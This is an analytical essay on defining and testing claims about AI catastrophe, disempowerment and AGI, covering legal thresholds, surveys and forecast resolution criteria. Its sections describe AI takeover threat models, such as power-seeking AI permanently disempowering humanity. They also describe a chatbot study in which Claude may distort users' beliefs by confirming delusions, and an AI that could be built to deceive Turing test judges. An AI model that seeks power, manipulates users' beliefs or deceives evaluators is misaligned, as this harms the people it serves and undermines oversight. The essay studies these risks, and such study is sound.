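Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and revises it. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't necessarily be bad if our descendants evolved into another species, provided they were as intelligent and sentient as we are. The revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, or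 a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which Greaves acknowledges is controversial. If the value of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction destroys nearly all the value still to come. It is less clear that extinction is so bad for people who judge an event by its effects on particular individuals, or who care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness. Some people even think extinction would be good overall because other animals would gain so much from it.

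If an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, observers may be unable to recognize one when it happens. They couldn't be sure that a worldwide totalitarian takeover qualified, because the regime might still collapse. Helping a stranger across the road could also qualify if, by a long chain of accidents, it led to such a takeover a century later. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on expected value, which weigh possible futures by their probability. Observers could then judge an event at the time, but they would have to agree on probabilities as well as values.

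The table shows how the definitions classify four invented events. The laws define risks rather than events, so their columns show whether a foreseeable risk of each event would count.

| Event | California and New York | EU | Tournament | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent made with a model's expert help kills 60 people | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| A thousand separate AI accidents kill one person each | No | Arguable | No | No |
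| A pandemic designed with a model's expert help kills 900 million people in two years, and humanity recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A permanent world dictatorship takes power with AI's help, without violence | No | Yes | No | Yes, on many views of value |

The definitions with the clearest numbers exclude the dictatorship, which many people would consider the worst of the four.

### Can evidence settle a value-laden claim?

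"Catastrophe" is a value-laden term, because applying it depends partly on a judgement of what is good, bad or important. Some people conclude that predictions of catastrophe are not really empirical. Their argument runs:

1. Whether an event is a catastrophe depends partly on how bad it is.
2. How bad it is depends on values as well as facts.
3. Evidence settles facts but not values.
4. Therefore evidence alone cannot settle whether an event is a catastrophe.
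5. Therefore nobody can test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Some philosophers reject step 3, since learning what an event did to its victims can change our view of how bad it was. Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth doesn't follow. Doctors chose the limit for high blood pressure partly by judging which risks are worth treating, and a nurse can still measure which patients are above it. Evidence can likewise settle a claim about catastrophe once people have settled the value judgments.

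In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel used the example of anaemia to distinguish two kinds of judgement. A vet can establish that an animal has too few red blood cells, which Nagel called "characterising", without deciding whether anaemia is bad, which he called "appraising". A forecaster can likewise predict that an AI system will kill more than 50 people in a single incident by 2030, and leave others to decide how bad that would be. She can also make a conditional claim, such as "if 50 deaths are enough for a catastrophe, AI will cause one by 2030".

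Making a claim about catastrophe conditional puts the disputed value judgment in the "if" clause. Someone who thinks a catastrophe requires 10,000 deaths can then accept the conditional claim and still deny that a catastrophe is coming. This helps both sides see what they disagree about. But it works only if people can state their values as something measurable. "If the total welfare of all future people is what matters" is a clear condition, but nobody could measure whether an event had destroyed a large fraction of that welfare.

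Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, thinks we shouldn't always try to separate empirical claims from value judgements. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about causes or correlations but defines at least one of its terms by a value judgement. Her main examples come from research on well-being, where finding that a policy improves people's lives presupposes a view of what makes a life go well. Replacing "well-being" with a neutral term would make the research easier to defend, but it would no longer answer the question people asked. Similarly, an answer about insured losses wouldn't tell someone whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

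Alexandrova holds that mixed claims can be objective if researchers follow three rules. They should state their value judgements openly, check whether the result depends on judgements that people dispute, and consult the people concerned if it does. The second rule is easy to apply to lives and money. Suppose we put a dollar value on each life lost, add the property damage, and call the event a catastrophe if the total exceeds $1 billion. An event that kills 300 people and destroys $2 billion of property qualifies whatever value we put on a life. One that kills 40 people and destroys $500 million of property qualifies only if a life is worth more than $12.5 million. Under the third rule, researchers would need to consult the people concerned before classifying the second event, but not the first.

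Consultation is the weakest part of her proposal when applied to AI. It may not produce agreement, and companies have more time and money for hearings than the likely victims do. For an existential catastrophe, most of the people with a stake in the answer have not been born, so they cannot be consulted.

People with different values will often agree, however, on whether an event is a catastrophe. An event that kills ten million people is one by any reasonable definition, except those made for a special purpose, such as the tournament's. A forecast of such an event can therefore be tested without first agreeing on values. But people who agree that an event is catastrophic may still disagree about how bad it is. Someone who counts only the people killed will say that the death of all eight billion of us is 80 times as bad as the death of 100 million. Someone who also counts the generations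 that would never exist may think it millions of times worse. They could therefore disagree sharply about how much to spend on preventing human extinction.

### The cost of being wrong

Values also affect claims that contain no value-laden words, such as "more than 50 people died". In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence should be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

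Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a region's hospital computers, and patients die because their treatment comes too late. No death certificate mentions the attack, so statisticians compare the number of deaths with that of a normal month. They estimate that the attack killed 60 people, with a 77 per cent chance that it killed more than 50 and so crossed California's threshold. An official who insists on being 95 per cent sure will not announce that it did. Like the scientist who waits for a 90 per cent chance before announcing AGI, she is in effect treating a false announcement as much worse than a missed catastrophe, in her case 19 times as bad. At 77 per cent, she should announce a catastrophe unless a false announcement is more than about 3.3 times as bad as missing one.

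Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such judgements come in well before the final verdict. In one of her cases, pathologists studying the toxic chemical dioxin looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. People who test AI models face similar choices. If a model gives a would-be poisoner advice that is mostly right but has one serious error, an evaluator must decide whether to record it as expert-level help. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence we demand, but not to take the place of evidence, so a company may not treat the prospect of profit as a reason to believe its model is harmless.

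The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already considered this, and objected that anyone who reports a probability of 77 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 77 per cent. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a hospital and an insurer can each weigh the statisticians' figure against their own costs. But a developer has to decide whether to report an incident.

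Legislators can make part of that decision in advance by specifying how much evidence is enough. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Signatories of the EU code must report a single death within ten days, even if they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to it. Such low standards make sense for reports, because failing to report an incident could lead to deaths, while a needless report wastes some officials' time. They would be too low for a public announcement that AI had caused a catastrophe.

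Better evidence can reduce this second influence of values. If hospital records raised the chance that more than 50 people died to 99.9 per cent, holding back would make sense only if the official considered a false announcement at least 999 times as bad as a missed catastrophe. The records would not help settle whether 50 deaths are as bad as $1 billion of damage.

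## What counts as disempowerment

Disempowerment is among the outcomes people fear most from AI, and it could happen even if people stay alive and grow rich. Writers on AI don't all mean the same thing by the word.

### How people use the word

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-step argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In the fifth step, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways end up "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little say in their own fate because humans as a group have so much more power, even though no single person rules the world. Carlsmith sets a threshold of more than $1 trillion of damage for the fourth step, but doesn't specify how much power people would have to lose in the fifth. He put the chance of all six steps happening at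 about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later, though he warned that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which makes disempowerment an alternative to extinction. Dung, in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, instead treats extinction as one form of disempowerment, writing of "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction".

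Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could be disempowered without any AI seeking power or taking over. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. As AI does more of that work and thinking, companies and governments lose a reason to serve people. People are disempowered once they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment they stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, and in absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs.

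Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, apply "disempowerment" to single conversations with a chatbot. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. In their example, someone who wants to save a forest asks an AI to write her comment on a development plan, and the comment misstates her position. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a very different harm.

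Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. AI systems dominate people if they have illegitimate power over them. They incapacitate people if they undermine people's ability to build good lives, for example by taking the resources people need for food and shelter. They disenfranchise humanity if AI systems, rather than humans, play the key role in deciding how civilisation develops.

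### What the word leaves open

These definitions differ on who loses power, over what, compared with what, for how long, and whether consent matters.

| Source | Who | Over what | Compared with | How long | Does consent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Nearly all humans | Power in general | The power of AI systems | Permanently | Yes, he is concerned only with an unintended loss |
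| AI Impacts survey | The human species | Not stated | Extinction, as a guide to severity | Permanently | Not stated |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | The economy, culture and the state | Roughly, people's influence today | Effectively for ever | Not much, since people may choose each step |
| Bales, on disenfranchisement | Humanity | The shape of civilisation | The influence people would otherwise have | Not stated | Not stated |
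| Sharma and colleagues | One user | Beliefs, value judgements and actions | The facts and the user's own values | Possibly one conversation | Partly, since deferring to an AI is not enough |

The same outcome can count as disempowerment against one baseline but not against another. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines disempowerment as the loss of humans' "current autonomy and dominance", whereas Bales compares people's influence with what it would otherwise have been. Suppose humanity's influence over its future could be measured from 0 to 1 and is 0.6 today. Without AI, it would fall to 0.3 by 2050 because dictatorships spread, but with AI it would fall only to 0.4. People would then have lost a third of their present influence but would still have more than they would have had without AI.

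Whether people count as disempowered also depends on whether we measure the amount they control or their share of the total. If the economy grows tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, and people's share of it falls from 90 per cent to 20, they control 200 units instead of 90. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, though someone who cares only about how well people live might call it progress.

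"Permanent" disempowerment is hard to establish because nobody can observe that a loss will last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more usable test, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. "Meaningful" and "realistic" are still vague, but an observer could ask what people would have to do to recover their influence and whether anyone could stop them.

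### Three hard cases

Suppose voters in a fair referendum hand control of taxes to an AI they trust. If they knew what they were doing, Carlsmith would not count this as the disempowerment he fears, because he thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice. In Bales's example, a basketball coach doesn't disempower his players by controlling their training with their consent and for their benefit. But an AI that took over enough decisions could disenfranchise humanity without dominating anyone. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about this even if people had welcomed every step toward it.

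If voters choose in a referendum to let an AI run the tax system, whether they have been disempowered depends mainly on whether they can reverse the decision. They have delegated a task if they can dismiss the AI at the next election and run the system without it. But if the officials who understood the system have retired and nobody can replace them, the voters have lost power, even if they are happy about it. Their consent also doesn't cover their children, who never voted.

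Suppose that 1,000 people control all advanced AI and everyone else has lost their influence. Carlsmith's fifth step would not be true, even though almost all of humanity is powerless, because the AI systems are doing what their owners want. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense either, because he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. He treats a seizure of power by people using AI as a separate kind of disempowerment. A survey respondent who expects such an elite can't tell whether "disempowerment of the human species" includes it, so two people who expect the same future could give very different answers.

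In the last case, people formally decide but always follow an AI's advice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives ratify algorithmic recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that politicians may turn to AI to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. But how often people agree with the advice doesn't show whether they still decide. A minister who has accepted 1,000 recommendations in a row may have an excellent adviser, or she may have stopped evaluating the advice. An auditor could test this by adding 20 recommendations that plainly contradict her stated aims. She still decides if she rejects 19 of them, but her approval is a formality if she accepts them all.

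### How wording changes survey answers

The AI Impacts survey put the question about extinction or disempowerment in three ways, each to a different group of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
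| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A disaster that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, so the second row should not be higher than the first, but it is, as it was in 2022. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Perhaps mentioning loss of control helped people imagine how the disaster would happen. The doubled median overstates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Depending on the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and a small rise in that share moves the median from 5 to 10 per cent if it takes the share past half.

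Another question asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a mean of 9 per cent and a median of 5. The survey's organisers suggest that most people who chose it had extinction or similar disempowerment in mind, because the two questions' medians are close. The means differ much more, at 9 and 16.2 per cent, possibly because of the word "disempowerment" or the different format.

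No version of the question asked about disempowerment alone. Suppose a researcher sees a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 15 per cent chance that people end up comfortable but powerless. She should answer 16 per cent if she thinks the second outcome is "similarly severe", and 1 per cent if she doesn't. Her value judgement alone changes her answer by 15 percentage points, which is as large as the survey's mean.

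Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed the question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. The wording affects people's answers, but that doesn't show the true figure is lower. In a related study that the organisers cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

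Comparing surveys is harder still. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event, about three times the AI researchers' figure. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, answered more than two years after the researchers, and read a version of the question that added the word "unimpeded". Nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

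### Measuring influence

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on four levels from none to severe. The ratings mostly covered the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140, was that Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. There were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret after sending a message Claude had written, in 0.018 per cent.

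These rates depend on the threshold for "severe". The analysis also describes 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, more than six times the number with severe potential. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues say, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

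The study's central value judgement is that people should live by their own values, meaning deep principles and not passing preferences. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. People who prize self-reliance will disagree. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a customer satisfaction measure would have rated those conversations above average.

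Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of disempowerment for whole societies but don't collect data on them. They start with labour's share of the American economy, which they say had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Treating a fall in that share as disempowerment assumes that earning an income gives people a kind of power that receiving one does not. If labour's share halved and the government paid people the difference, they could buy as much as before but would depend on the government. Other proposed indicators include AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. Tax law was hard to understand long before AI, so complexity alone would be poor evidence that AI had disempowered people.

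*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture with four parts: how much culture people produce, how far they control what others see, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A person's oversight of what others see counts as meaningful only if they have the authority to overrule the software and do so more often than a set minimum. This rule excludes officials who approve everything, but it also excludes people who rarely overrule their software because it is good, and it counts those who overrule it at random. AI-made culture gets full marks for diversity whenever it is at least as varied as human culture was, so machines could make nearly everything without lowering that part of the index.

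A mathematical measure doesn't avoid value judgements either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One averages the best result a person could achieve over many possible goals. Someone has to decide how likely each goal is, and a person who gets rich whatever she does scores highly although she controls nothing. Another measures how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, whatever she wants. A prisoner who could turn his cell light a thousand different colours would score highly on it.

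### Can anyone refute gradual disempowerment?

A sceptic might argue that the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues fits any outcome:

1. If people lose influence, the thesis predicted it.
2. If people keep their influence, the process has not gone far enough.
3. If people prosper, their prosperity hides the loss.
4. Therefore no outcome can refute the thesis.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues gives the sceptic some support, because it says that incremental progress in AI "could" lead to an irreversible loss of human influence but gives no date. They expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything, so rising wages in the 2020s would not count against their claim. They also leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.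 Until someone answers those questions, defenders of the claim can call almost any change a step towards disempowerment while critics call it ordinary progress.

But the thesis also includes a claim about causes, which could turn out to be false. Kulveit and colleagues don't list observations that would refute it, but their argument implies several predictions. They say institutions have served people reliably only because they needed people, so institutions that need people less should serve them worse. Their main example is the "rentier state", which gets more of its revenue from oil than from taxes and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. Norway is an awkward case for them because it has remained a democracy since it found oil, though it was one beforehand and still taxes its citizens heavily. They also predict that misalignment in one system will spread to others, and that those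 who refuse to replace people will lose out to those who replace them.

Someone could turn this thesis into a forecast. Suppose that over ten years AI takes over far more paid work in ten countries than in ten others. If the thesis is right, governments in the first group should become less likely to adopt policies that most voters want. If they adopt half of such policies both at the start and at the end, that would be evidence against the thesis. A defender could say that the effect appears only when AI does nearly all the work, but should say what share of work that means before the ten years begin.

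Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, organised resistance and sudden reversals, as in earlier periods of technological change. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether the state, culture and the economy might correct one another, but argue that each remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a government that supports people whom AI has put out of work gains power over them. Jedlička is right, though, that they say little about strikes, protest movements or parties that might win elections by opposing AI.

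A claim that people have permanently lost influence would be wrong if they later organised and won it back. Whether they could is partly an empirical question. A contributor to an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, asks whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If rival states' AI diplomats could end an arms race that human diplomats could not, societies might also agree to limit how far they replace people with AI. If the diplomats only found cleverer ways to threaten each other, there would be a stronger case that the loss is permanent.

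Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect AI to do, not only to what it does. Warnings about disempowerment could therefore help prevent it, much as a rumour can cause a bank to fail. Defenders of the thesis could then fairly say that their prediction failed because people acted on it. To keep this from excusing any failed prediction, they would have to say in advance which laws or movements they think could prevent disempowerment.

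## Resolution criteria in forecasts and bets

Anyone who runs a forecasting contest or takes a bet has to be able to say afterwards who was right. If the question is just "AGI by 2030", participants are likely to disagree in 2031 about whether AGI arrived. Organizers and bettors therefore write resolution criteria before anyone makes a forecast.

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed a test for such wording, called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, but adds no judgement of her own, could answer yes or no without asking what any of the words mean. Suppose she foresees that the best system at the end of 2030 will be on rung 700 of the task ladder. She can say that no system will do 800 of the tasks by then, but she can't say whether the best one is AGI without asking what the term means.

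A forecasting question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless, either because the people resolving it may never get the evidence they need or because the question is precise about something nobody wants to know.

### The first "weakly general AI"

The best-known attempt to write criteria for AGI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that the user Anthony (2020) posted on the forecasting platform Metaculus on 18 January 2020. About 1,800 people have since predicted a date. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the four criteria. A single system must meet all of them, and each should be easy for a typical college-educated person.

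| Criterion | What the system must do | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | The contest ended after 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version, such as WinoGrande | A program soon beat this score on WinoGrande |
| School mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Chatbots passed the score, but developers don't publish their training data |
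| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this difficult Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No general system is known to have done it |

The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing. This excludes a bundle of separate programs. It also excludes Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a human baseline at Montezuma's Revenge in 2020 but could only play Atari games and had practised for far more than 100 hours.

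Several commentators think the game is the only criterion left to meet. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said so in February 2026. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the other three criteria "long since saturated". That is probably true of the Winograd schemas.

It is much more doubtful that AI has met the Turing test criterion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, says that four judges in the finals each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes, and that a bot had to fool half of the judges to win silver. The people who mistook GPT-4.5 for a human had only five minutes. Metaculus's administrators have said they interpret the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, who can look for a machine's weak points. A commenter in *Is weakly general AI already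 possible* suggested that a judge could identify GPT-4 by proposing a board game. A judge could also ask how to make a chemical weapon and look for a polite refusal. Passing would require a system built specially to hide such signs, and companies have little reason to build one.

The word "reliably" also causes trouble. If judges could only guess which contestant was the bot, each would pick it as the human half the time, and the chance that at least two of four did so would be 11 in 16, or 69 per cent. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the silver medal in almost a third of contests. A later Metaculus question avoids this by defining a pass exactly: at least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five humans, a judge counts towards a pass unless they rank the AI last, which a judge ranking at random would do one time in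 six. With four such judges, the AI would pass about 98 per cent of the time. This lower bar also makes it easier for an imperfect machine to pass, but the question compensates by requiring at least two hours of conversation and judges who know how AI systems fail.

The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data passes Howard's test, since a clairvoyant could count them. Everyone else has to rely on the developer, who may not know the number and has no duty to disclose it.

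The question was still open in the second half of 2026, partly because it resolves only when someone shows a system meeting the criteria or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. A laboratory whose models prove theorems gains little by having one explore a pyramid in a 1980s video game. The feat no longer looks remote, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a long adventure game, in about 50 hours.

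### What the median measures

In August 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027. It moved to 17 October 2027 by October and to 23 June 2028 by June 2026, 14 months later than the August forecast. Over the same period AI progressed faster than almost everyone had forecast, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many forecasters had probably noticed that nobody was running the tests needed to resolve the question. Later in 2026 the median was back at 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the distribution between September 2026 and November 2029. The median alone doesn't show whether forecasters had changed their minds about AI capabilities or about the chance that someone would demonstrate them.

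Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general AI". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives its opening criterion as a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a model car, a complicated manual task. At least some humans must be able to meet the criteria, but a typical graduate need not. Longterm Wiki recorded the median forecast moving from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, and it then moved to 8 November 2030.

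Many readers will take these dates as forecasts of AGI in whatever sense they have in mind. All the tests are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to carry out a month-long project. A system could also do most office work and fail because it had no hands to build the car. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asked whether the system that passes would really deserve to be called AGI. The market stood at 76 per cent, though hardly anyone had traded. It resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so it depends on the same vague term.

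Nobody knows how many forecasters have read the criteria. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* lists a two-hour Turing test among the requirements for weakly general AI, although that test belongs to the stricter question. A more accurate question title, such as "When will one system pass these four tests?", would attract fewer readers but would be less likely to mislead them.

### Literal wording and intended meaning

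In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games". Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, considered whether Agent57 had done this by beating the human baseline on 57 games. There are hundreds of Atari games, so on the most literal reading it had not. Grace thought respondents probably meant the standard set of 57, or at most every game for the Atari 2600 console.

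Grace then argued that the wider reading probably gave the same answer. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from 123 suitable ones. If Agent57's methods would have failed on five of the 123, a random 50 would have missed all five only about 7 per cent of the time. She acknowledged that this argument is weaker if researchers had spent years tuning their methods to the chosen games. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, which left time to fix a few failures. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, and suggested waiting a few weeks in case someone found a problem. Respondents had given it even odds of being feasible by 2026, so if she was right, it became feasible about six years ahead of that date.

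The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 per cent and Christiano put it below 8. The AI had to exist before the contest. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether to count a model that appeared after a contest and did well on its problems without having seen them. One argued that this would show that "the technical capability exists", while others wanted to apply the date strictly. They left the ruling to the two bettors. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, the gold-medal standard. The dispute no longer mattered after that result.

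People on the prediction market Polymarket traded more than $100 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. That June, he came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the rules required a consensus of credible reporting, and the market settled as "No". Even a clairvoyant who knew every detail of the jacket couldn't have said who should win. Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets are forever "gaming resolution criteria".

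Everyone can read literal criteria in advance, and no judge can bend them towards the side he favours. But a forecaster can be right about the world and still lose on a detail that nobody had thought about. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that AI would probably not write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal that year. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write such a paper. Cotra called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. Her appeal to the spirit of the prediction is easy to trust because she was judging against herself.

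A reading of a vague claim is harder to trust when a critic chooses it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that the very best models would remain proprietary. The grader in *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* admits that this came true on a narrow reading, but marks it on a broader one because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on it. This is a good reason, and he states it openly, but he still chose the reading after the event. Question writers can avoid most of this problem by stating the question's purpose in the criteria and saying that it counts only where the wording leaves a case open.

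### One threshold or several

A single threshold is easy to report, but it loses information when the outcome falls just to one side of it. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano also gave less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. The 2025 systems won gold but failed on that problem, so AI looked far ahead of his expectations on the gold medal but not on the hardest problem. In 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42.

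Cotra set two thresholds in each of five areas, an easier task and a harder one. She thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of doing the harder one. For party planning, the easier task was a child's birthday with about 20 guests and the harder one was a wedding with 100. In August she judged that AI systems were clearly far from managing the wedding, but she couldn't tell whether they could manage the birthday. She consulted two AI models, and only one answered that AI had probably done it already. Using several thresholds helps only if they are far enough apart, and she later thought that her two for making videos were too close.

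When a term covers several abilities, the writer must also decide how many of them a system needs. Metaculus requires all four, so a single unmet criterion can keep the question open for years. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If each item had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all four would succeed 66 per cent of the time, and at least eight of ten would succeed 93 per cent of the time. Under the looser rule, AI can fail a badly chosen item and still meet the threshold. But some of the ten are as vague as "AGI", such as writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality or making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage agreed to let a panel of judges decide.

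### Judges, vanished tests and amendments

Naming a judge in advance settles who decides cases the text leaves open, but it can also deter people who distrust the judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve based on whether "industry experts" agreed, and one trader refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. On the Metaculus question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith would vote on a disputed case. The two Olympiad bettors could rule on their own bet because each had a public reputation to protect and both knew what they had meant.

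Tests can also disappear before a question resolves. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" on 14 March 2025 because the contest never returned. That kept forecasters from losing points over an event that had become impossible, but it wasted everyone's effort. Anthony's question avoided this problem because he asked for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, though someone now has to decide which tests are of that type. It is better to name a substitute at the start, or a person who will choose one, and to keep "ambiguous" as a last resort.

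Published scores can change too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes a note that its figure for OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publication. The median forecast was 60, so the correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* defines AGI as a score above 95 on the ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its description gives GPT-5 a score of 58, but the total in their paper is 57. A one-point difference could decide the market when a system gets close to 95. Question writers can prevent this by stating which version of a score counts and on what date.

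### Grading forecasts that had no criteria

Todd's scorecard covers both forecasts with precise criteria and looser ones, so it shows how much criteria help. On a forecasting panel he had predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. He could score his panel forecasts exactly, with three outcomes inside his stated ranges and two cases where AI had moved much faster. For the looser expectations in an article he wrote in March 2025, he could say only that "about three were on track and three or four were too slow". The article had also said that the next leap after 2026 "might" bring problem solving beyond the human level, which no outcome could refute.

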